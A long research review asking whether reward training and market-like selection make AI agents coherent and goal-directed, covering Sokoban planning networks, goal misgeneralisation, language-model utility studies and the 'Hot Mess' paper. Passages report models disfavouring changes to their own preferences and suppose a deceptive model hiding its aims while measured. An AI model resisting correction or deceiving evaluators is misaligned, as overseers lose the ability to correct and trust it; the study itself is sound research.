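A market selects by changing how much money each trader controls. Economists have long suggested that this favours traders with accurate beliefs, and Blume and Easley (2006) work through an example in *The Market Organism*. In the example, a market sells two tickets on a coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $1 for tails. This market is complete, because traders can bet on every possible outcome. Each trader has logarithmic utility, so doubling their wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. They do best by dividing their stake between the tickets in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is.

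Ann correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, while Bob believes it is 0.6. If each invests $100, Ann spends $50 on heads and Bob spends $60. Together they spend $110 of their $200 on heads, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45. If the coin lands heads, Ann has $90.91 and Bob has $109.09. If it lands tails, Ann has $111.11 and Bob has $88.89.

The ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is therefore multiplied by 0.5/0.6 after heads and by 0.5/0.4 after tails. In 100 rounds with 50 of each, it changes by a factor of

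(0.5/0.6)⁵⁰ × (0.5/0.4)⁵⁰ = (0.25/0.24)⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7

Ann then has about 89% of the money, and the price of a heads ticket has fallen to about 51 cents. But Bob will be ahead after 100 rounds if the coin lands heads at least 56 times, which has about a 14% chance. After 1,000 rounds, his chance of being ahead is below 0.1%.

A market's price can move toward the truth even when none of the traders learns anything. Blume and Easley show that each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in that trader's theory would. If no trader is right, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken belief.

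This result is weaker evidence about coherence than it first appears, because Blume and Easley assume that every trader already maximises expected utility. Selection therefore has no incoherent preferences to remove. Selection also favours traders who save more. If Bob reinvests 98% of his wealth each round and Ann only 95%, Bob's higher saving outweighs his error, and Ann's share eventually shrinks to nothing.

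*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) describes an earlier model by Blume and Easley in which everyone saves at the same rate. In that model, the market selects for a particular attitude to risk and can drive out a rational trader with accurate beliefs. Suppose Carol knows that the coin is fair and wants only the highest expected winnings. If a ticket that pays $1 on tails costs 45 cents, she puts all her money on tails because her expected return is 11%, even though she has an even chance of losing everything. Her preferences are coherent, but after ten rounds at such prices, she has less than one chance in a thousand of having any money left.

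Real markets are also incomplete, because nobody sells a ticket for every possible event. Suppose the weather can be sunny, rainy or snowy, and traders can bet only on whether it will be sunny. Dan and Eve agree that the chance of sun is 50%. Dan thinks the rest is nearly all rain, and Eve thinks it is nearly all snow. If each would be equally well off in rain and snow, they will make the same trades, so whichever of them is wrong will do no worse than the other. Coury and Sciubba prove that traders in incomplete markets can survive with beliefs that never approach the truth. They also show that these beliefs can affect prices, and that a trader who holds them can survive even if she saves less than better-informed traders. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, likewise found that their result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders' preferences can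 affect who survives.

### Directed updates and missing rivals

Like an incomplete market, training can't correct a mistake that never affects the reward. But it has an advantage over both markets and evolution, because gradient descent estimates which way to move every weight and can therefore build on many small advantages at once. In the coin market, Bob loses money but never changes his mind. In evolution, mutations arise whether or not they help, and most helpful ones die out by chance. A new mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. So if a needless step slightly lowers the expected reward, training will tend to remove it more reliably than evolution would.

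Most training also lacks rivals. *Agency and Coherence* describes machine learning models as usually trained in a "solipsistic" world, where gradient descent adjusts them to their data and nobody exploits their mistakes. The essay predicts that this creates less pressure for coherence than a world of scheming competitors would, but says that enough training could make up for the difference.

Some programs have rivals in training, such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. But competition doesn't always produce steady progress. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports an experiment in which selection acted on both yeast cells and a virus inside them, and the evolved yeast were less fit than their ancestors. A program trained only against its latest opponents could similarly get better at beating them but start losing to opponents it used to beat.

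## Do networks trained by reward plan, and do they pursue one goal?

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network while it runs and change any of them to see what happens, whereas biologists mostly have to judge animals by what they do. Researchers have used this access to look for planning in networks trained by reward. They have also put similar networks in unfamiliar settings to find out what the networks steer toward.

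### Planning without a planning module

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a marked target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong move can make a level unsolvable. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often block another box's path.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used reward alone to train networks to play Sokoban, without giving them a model of the rules or a procedure for looking ahead. The most reliable design had three layers, ran them three times before each move, and carried its internal state to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. Three designs with some built-in planning structure solved 56% to 84%.

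Other results suggested planning. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Networks of this type solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when Guez and colleagues made them wait a few steps before their first move. A simpler kind of network trained on the same game gained nothing from waiting, so training with reward alone doesn't guarantee this ability. The successful design also suits Sokoban unusually well, because its internal state has a set of numbers for each square of the board.

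Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so the network could still have had a large collection of habits that took a few steps to settle on a move.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network built to Guez and colleagues' design. For each square of the board, some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own steps. These probes did far better than control probes fitted to the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

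A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information it finds. A passenger can predict when a train will leave by watching the crowd on the platform, but moving the crowd wouldn't change the departure time. Researchers therefore also edit the network's internal numbers and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its state so that the probe would read "never" on squares along the short route, and would read a step toward the long route at its start. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random patterns. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each kind:

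| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An agent that only reacted to its current surroundings would not need a record of what will happen on distant squares. The control with random edits matters because merely disturbing the network sometimes made it take the longer route.

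Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and lets them guide its actions. Their evidence for evaluation is the weakest, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network first marked out a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. But they found that the plan matched the network's later behaviour more closely when they held the agent still for five steps.

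Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the alternative directions counted as a success. The agent's own steps were also fairly easy to predict, but editing them worked in only 7% of cases. Later work by the same group suggests this is because the plan for the agent's steps affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box.

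### When circling is useful

Sometimes the network walked in a circle without touching a box. This could increase its expected reward, although it looks like the useless detour from X to Y to Z and back. The network lost 0.1 reward for every step and gained 10 for finishing a level. A step away and back loses 0.2, so it increases expected reward if the extra time raises the chance of finishing by more than 2 percentage points, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards for placing boxes.

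Taufeeque and colleagues found several signs that most of these circles gave the network time to improve its plan. The plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during a circle, compared with 0.60 at similar points in other attempts. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained new networks that could stand still and were penalized less for it than for moving, standing still replaced much of the circling.

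Counting every circle as a failure of plan coherence would therefore penalize this network for behavior that helped it succeed. But some circles were pointless. Once the network had made a level impossible, it went in circles until time ran out.

### A search the designers didn't write

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In 2024 they found little evidence of search. They could not find where the network stored the value of each plan, and had low confidence in this negative result.

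They revised this view after tracing the mechanism in more detail. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes internal grids with one number for each square of the board. In a grid for "right", a high number on a square means a box should move right from there. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a little at a time. Where a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

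To test this account, they removed what the network had stored in these grids from earlier steps. Removing it from all 59 path grids cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while removing it from the other 37 grids cut the share by 10.5%. Removing it from a random 37 path grids still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't fully explain the difference. They found the same components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

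This counts as inner search. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, because its search serves a goal. But that goal doesn't exactly match the reward. The reward penalizes every step, while the strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

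The search is also much narrower than the general-purpose search Wentworth describes. It plans routes for boxes, and the experiments give no evidence that it could plan anything else. They do show that training by reward can produce search when the task rewards it and the network's design makes it easy to learn.

### Look-ahead in chess and poetry

Chess provides a second example, although it is not clear that reward produced it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interventions showed that information on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on Leela's choice of current move.

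Jenner and colleagues picked positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their result shows that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but that this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets", and argues that in these cases the network works out a good plan through look-ahead, but learned preferences override it.

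Leela's network learned partly by imitating the moves that a separate search program chose, so it may have learned look-ahead by copying that search. Sokoban is therefore better evidence that *reward* produces planning. Guez and colleagues had already asked whether a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, though the answer may not matter much for predicting what the network will do.

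Language models raise the same difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. But the model may have learned this in pretraining, because predicting verse is easier for a network that can anticipate the rhyme. The result doesn't show which kind of training produced the planning.

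### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A program that plans may pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, a program keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue such a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. The agent had always reached the coin and the wall together in training, so the reward had not favoured going to the coin over going to the wall.

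The problem became less common as the researchers placed the coin randomly more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that fairly modest variation in the coin's position was enough to correct the problem. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

A maze experiment suggests that a trained network can have several drives, rather than simply learning one goal in place of another, as the CoinRun agent appears to have done. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which Turner helped to write, examined a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. In other mazes, the network's behaviour reflected drives toward the cheese and toward the top-right corner,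 among others, and their influence depended on the maze.

### What an agent values

Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents on one object each and another 96 in two stages, usually with a different object in the second stage.

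Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it ran out of time. They did this 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen in training. They summarised each agent's choices using Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

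P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

These scores work only if the agent's choices are consistent. If an agent chooses red crosses twice as often as blue rings, and blue rings twice as often as black diamonds, the scores imply that it will choose red crosses four times as often as black diamonds, or 80% of the time. An agent with circular preferences would break this rule.

To test whether the choices fit together, Brown and Young calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases. Some of the misses were probably chance. With 100 mazes per pair, an agent with no preference would still show a gap of ten percentage points or more over a third of the time, and a gap that large is not excluded as a near-tie.

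So the agents showed a good deal of preference coherence among objects they had never had to compare in training. This is some of the most direct evidence that training by reward can produce coherence as a side effect. But an agent can rank its options consistently without having a single goal, just as a diner can rank every dish on a menu and still enjoy many of them. Brown and Young's agents likewise responded to several features of the objects they had trained on, and generally more to shape than to colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

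### How earlier goals affect later ones

An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second round of training did not discourage these preferences, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds to distract the agent.

When two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new one less than it would have without the earlier training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, every feature starts at zero, and training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level c. If the object's current value is v, each of its two features gains

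(c − v) / 2

Suppose c is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 1 and diamond a value of 1. A red cross now already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The results for different orders are:

| Training order | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
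| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Order matters here only when the goals share a feature, which is also what Brown and Young observed. In the first row, the agent would value a red diamond (2.5) above a red cross (2), although its latest training rewarded only the cross. Their full model lets features change at different rates and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.

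They fitted this model to all their agents, including 190 more trained with a distracting object in the maze, and measured how far its predictions were from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.151. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, at 0.153, but one that used only the last goal had an error of 0.204. Random guessing gave 0.368. An agent's earlier goals therefore substantially affected its behaviour, but their order usually made little difference.

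### Two kinds of variety

Agents trained on a larger number of distinct features also pursued more kinds of object. A single goal has two features, and two goals can have up to four between them. Brown and Young assigned a score of zero to reaching no object. Most objects had average scores below zero, but the scores were higher for agents with longer and more varied training.

The effects of training length and variety are hard to separate in this comparison, because 12 of the 20 agents trained on two features had only one stage of training. All 40 agents trained on three features and all 48 trained on four had two stages, so only the comparison between those two groups holds length constant.

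In CoinRun, more variety made agents better at pursuing the one intended goal, but the researchers there varied something different. Moving the coin around separates it from the wall, and only the coin still earns the reward. Adding a blue diamond to training gives the agent another rewarded object without teaching it to stop going to red crosses. Developers who train a model on many kinds of task probably make both kinds of change, which may make the model better at recognising what each task requires while also giving it more things to pursue.

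The Sokoban networks show that reward can produce a planner. But Brown and Young's results suggest that variety can give an agent more aims instead of combining them into one, which weakens the inference from general ability to a single goal.

Brown and Young used one network design and one type of task, and trained each agent only once. Their mazes ended when the agent reached an object, so they couldn't test whether it would give up something it valued now to get more later. They also didn't look for planning inside their agents, and the Sokoban networks had only one kind of goal to plan for. So we still don't know whether a network that plans well would make one plan for several goals or just plan for whichever goal is in front of it.

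## Do more capable language models behave more coherently?

More capable language models make choices that are more consistent with a single ranking of the options. But on hard questions, their mistakes are no more alike from one attempt to the next than those of less capable models, and are sometimes less alike. It is harder to say whether more capable models are also more goal-directed, because researchers disagree about how to measure goal-directedness, and some doubt it can be measured objectively.

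### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Brown and Young tested whether each maze agent's choices were consistent with one another by offering it every pair of 24 objects. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a similar test on 23 language models, using 500 outcomes described in words, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also asked it with the outcomes in the opposite order. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that were still hard to rank after earlier answers.

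A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from answer to answer around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

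Suppose a language model's utilities for a kayak, a horse and an apartment average 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of one half, so that the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The model should choose the horse over the kayak and the apartment over the horse 84% of the time each, and the apartment over the kayak 98% of the time. If it usually chose the kayak over the apartment instead, no set of averages could fit all three results. Like Brown and Young, the researchers fitted their scores to some of a model's choices and used those scores to predict the rest.

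These predictions became more accurate as models' scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that Mazeika and colleagues used as a measure of capability. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. Larger models were also more decisive, but this alone would not explain why cycles became rarer, since a model could hold circular preferences firmly.

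Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a coherent chooser also ranks gambles by their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models followed this rule more closely. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

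Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the fitted ranking has some influence outside the multiple-choice format, though a model that always followed it would have scored 100%. The questions were still hypothetical, and the models lost nothing by choosing inconsistently.

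### Order, wording and the missing third answer

Sometimes a model chose "A" whichever outcome came first, as GPT-4o did when offered $3,000 or a car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the instructions don't allow it, and they counted such cases as an even split. In support, they point out that GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised it to $10,000 and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000. Counting these cases as even splits also made the fitted utilities predict many models' choices much better.

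But a bias toward the letter A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close cases and have no effect where the model strongly favoured one option. Even if the model has no preference in the close cases, it could have one of Thornley's preferential gaps instead of being indifferent. An extra dollar could distinguish the two, but changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large. The fitted model also treats both as a 50% chance. The test therefore shows that larger models are more decisive, but it can't show that their preferences are complete in the sense the theorem requires. The models could have revealed a gap if the test had allowed an answer such as "I can't compare these".

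Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording mattered, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on the exact wording. However, a correlation across many outcomes can stay high while neighbouring outcomes swap ranks, and someone looking for a money pump needs only a few inconsistent choices.

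A larger change in a question's format can produce conflicting answers. When GPT-4o chose between pairs of outcomes, its choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But according to Mazeika and colleagues, when asked directly whether it values one country's people more than another's, the model may answer no. Its choices can therefore fit a single ranking even when its direct answers contradict that ranking.

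Pretraining on human text, rather than selection for success at tasks, could also explain the rise in coherence. More capable models had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain them on overlapping text. A network that gets better at predicting what people write will also get better at predicting what they prefer, and people share many preferences.

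Such a network can produce very different rankings depending on the prompt. When the researchers had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A utility function may therefore fit one set of a model's preferences well even if the model adopts whatever ranking the context suggests.

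Mazeika and colleagues presented models with futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable the model, the more its answers tended to disfavour reversals of strong preferences. This bears on whether a coherent model would try to keep its preferences, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Making the same mistake twice

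Mazeika and colleagues averaged over a model's answers to find its typical preference. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the variation that averaging removes. They wanted to know whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. They had models attempt each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

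Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from the average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model repeatedly writes the same piece of software, and one automatic test scores each version 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If each version passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

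| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing. The name makes some sense, because a model that fails nine times in ten has a consistent fault, while one that fails one time in ten has an occasional lapse. But a model can also become more "incoherent" by improving. If a model always passes half of its tests and always fails the other half, its error-incoherence is zero. If it then learns to pass the other half on 50% of attempts, its error-incoherence rises to 50%.

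Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how an AI would respond to situations such as being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but other versions gave similar results.

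The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked because its answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found decisive preferences, perhaps because their models had to answer with a single letter, while Sonnet 4 reasoned in writing first. A model may have a steady first reaction and still reach different conclusions when it reasons at length.

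Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were much less consistent with one another, although they were about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that the difference in consistency could still be due to the questions. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more.

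The result also doesn't mean that thinking for longer makes a model inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may often be a sign that a model has gone wrong, whereas the researchers think a larger budget probably helps by letting the model find and correct more mistakes. They can't be sure, because developers don't publish how these budgets work.

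Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made more consistent errors on easy questions. But on the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. The patterns were broadly similar in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, except that Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more consistent. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, for example, variance halves but its share of the error rises from a third to a half. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions, where the larger Qwen3 models reduced bias faster than variance. If selection favours consistency because inconsistent attempts often fail, we should look for a fall in variance itself, and a rise in its share of the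 error isn't evidence against that.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias again fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But this experiment tests a somewhat different kind of consistency. The networks always gave their most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

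### Does random error say anything about goals?

You can't tell much about someone's goals just from whether their errors vary or repeat. Errors can vary because of a lack of skill: a traveller with a poor sense of direction may be determined to reach the airport and still get lost in a different place every time. They can also repeat because of a false belief, so if a quiz contestant always gives the same wrong date for a battle, that is no reason to think the contestant wants to get it wrong.

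RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, similarly objects to using the small networks as evidence about advanced AI, because their bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. He also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but it makes so few errors that the large share of variance is no reason to think it couldn't steadily pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent.

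A commenter under the same post adds that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, so a grader who expected one particular move would record high variance.

One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism. The author told RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues' paper now uses "error-incoherence", and its claims are about what kind of failure to expect when a model fails.

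A capable model that pursues the wrong outcome should often fail in the same direction, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the wall. Another commenter argues that we should expect such consistent failures if skills carry over to new situations better than intended goals do. Inconsistent errors in a capable model are therefore some evidence that it isn't steadily pursuing an unintended outcome on those tasks.

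I think this is weak evidence, because most of the tasks were exam questions and software repairs, which give a model little opportunity to pursue any goal other than the task. RobertM notes that a deceptive model could appear friendly and make only random errors while someone was measuring it. Hägele and colleagues warn that their tasks had well-specified targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more accurately, and its failures would become more consistent.

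The idea behind the paper came from a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

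The survey's description of coherence combined how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first criterion because it has only one simple job, while a large company does badly because it has many aims, even if it coordinates them skilfully. The survey may therefore have found that people associate intelligence with complicated goals, rather than that intelligent things undermine themselves.

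### Using ability toward a goal

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a direct measure of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate it with a mouse in a maze. The observer picks a possible goal, such as reaching the cheese, and measures how well they can predict the mouse's movements by assuming it is pursuing that goal. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best route gets the highest. This resembles the test in the earlier reply to Shah's twitching robot example, where a system counts as goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser helps to predict its behaviour.

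A mouse with a poor sense of smell could want the cheese badly and still get a low score. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for language models. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that Everitt's team first estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, then works out how well it could do a task with those abilities, and compares this with how well it actually does.

Suppose a model has to book the cheapest of five flights. If it chose at random, it would succeed 20% of the time. Suppose also that separate tests of how well it reads prices and adds fees suggest it could succeed 80% of the time if it used those skills fully. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it has achieved 40 of the 60 percentage points available above chance, or two thirds. In this hypothetical case, the model may have the necessary skills but fail to apply them fully to the goal.

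This comparison is useful for the argument about selection because it separates goal-directedness from ability, which simple success rates combine. However, it measures only how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, so a model could do very well and still have no aim between tasks. Tests of goal drift over long runs have the same limit because they also begin by assigning a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several problems for any measure of this kind. If a maze contains no cheese, no route leads to it, so wandering at random is as good as any plan. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when nothing a system does can affect the goal, which seems reasonable. A harder problem is deciding what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or any food, and it would move the same way in all three cases until the observer changes what is in the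 maze.

Behavior is even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may have lost the scent or be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

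This limits what we can infer from a single score, but such scores can still be useful. If a model keeps steering toward the same result as researchers vary the obstacles, wording and alternatives, fewer descriptions of its goal will fit its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would prefer to run realistic simulations with several agents and observe how goal-directed behaviour arises.

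### A test that needs no named goal

An observer can also ask whether a program looks as though it is pursuing *something*, without saying what. Every policy is the best one for some reward, as Shah's robot shows, but some policies are best for many more rewards than others are. Researchers working in small simulated environments used this fact to define the coherence of a policy π as

C(π) = P(π if chosen to maximise a random reward) / P(π if chosen at random)

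For example, an environment with ten states and four possible actions in each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Choosing a policy at random would produce any particular one about once in a million tries. If maximising random rewards produced that policy once in 100,000 tries, the policy's coherence would be about 10.

Estimating such small probabilities directly would take too long, so the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of the two kinds of policy to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns a probability q that a policy came from maximising a reward, the policy's estimated coherence is q/(1 − q), so a q of 80% gives a coherence of 4. One useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was.

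Rewards that arrive at every step can make almost any behaviour worthwhile, including walking in circles. A further experiment therefore used a simulated taxi to compare policies trained with rewards only for final states and policies trained with random rewards for every move. The new classifier's results matched the researchers' expectations both on policies trained to do the taxi's real job and on copies in which they had altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

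The classifier rated policies trained on the real job for up to roughly 10,000 episodes as more coherent than not, but its ratings began to fall as the policies trained further. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier didn't work well on policies trained for much longer than the examples it learned from. That is a serious weakness in a tool for studying how training affects coherence.

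The method would also be hard to use on a language model because it requires a map of the possible states and actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token inputs, and the number grows exponentially with input length.

### Looking for goals in the weights

Researchers could avoid some of these problems if they could find a goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that researchers can't count on finding one, because different networks can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow will find the cheese in a maze where only the cheese is yellow, without representing cheese.

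To test whether a network's weights reveal its goals, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then used classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither a simple classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance.

This is weak evidence that goals are unreadable in general. The networks sorted points into two groups and did not act in any environment, so "goal" means only the task they had learned. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because we can arrange ten internal units of a typical network in about 3.6 million ways, each with a different list of weights, without changing what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers might have been unsuited to the problem.

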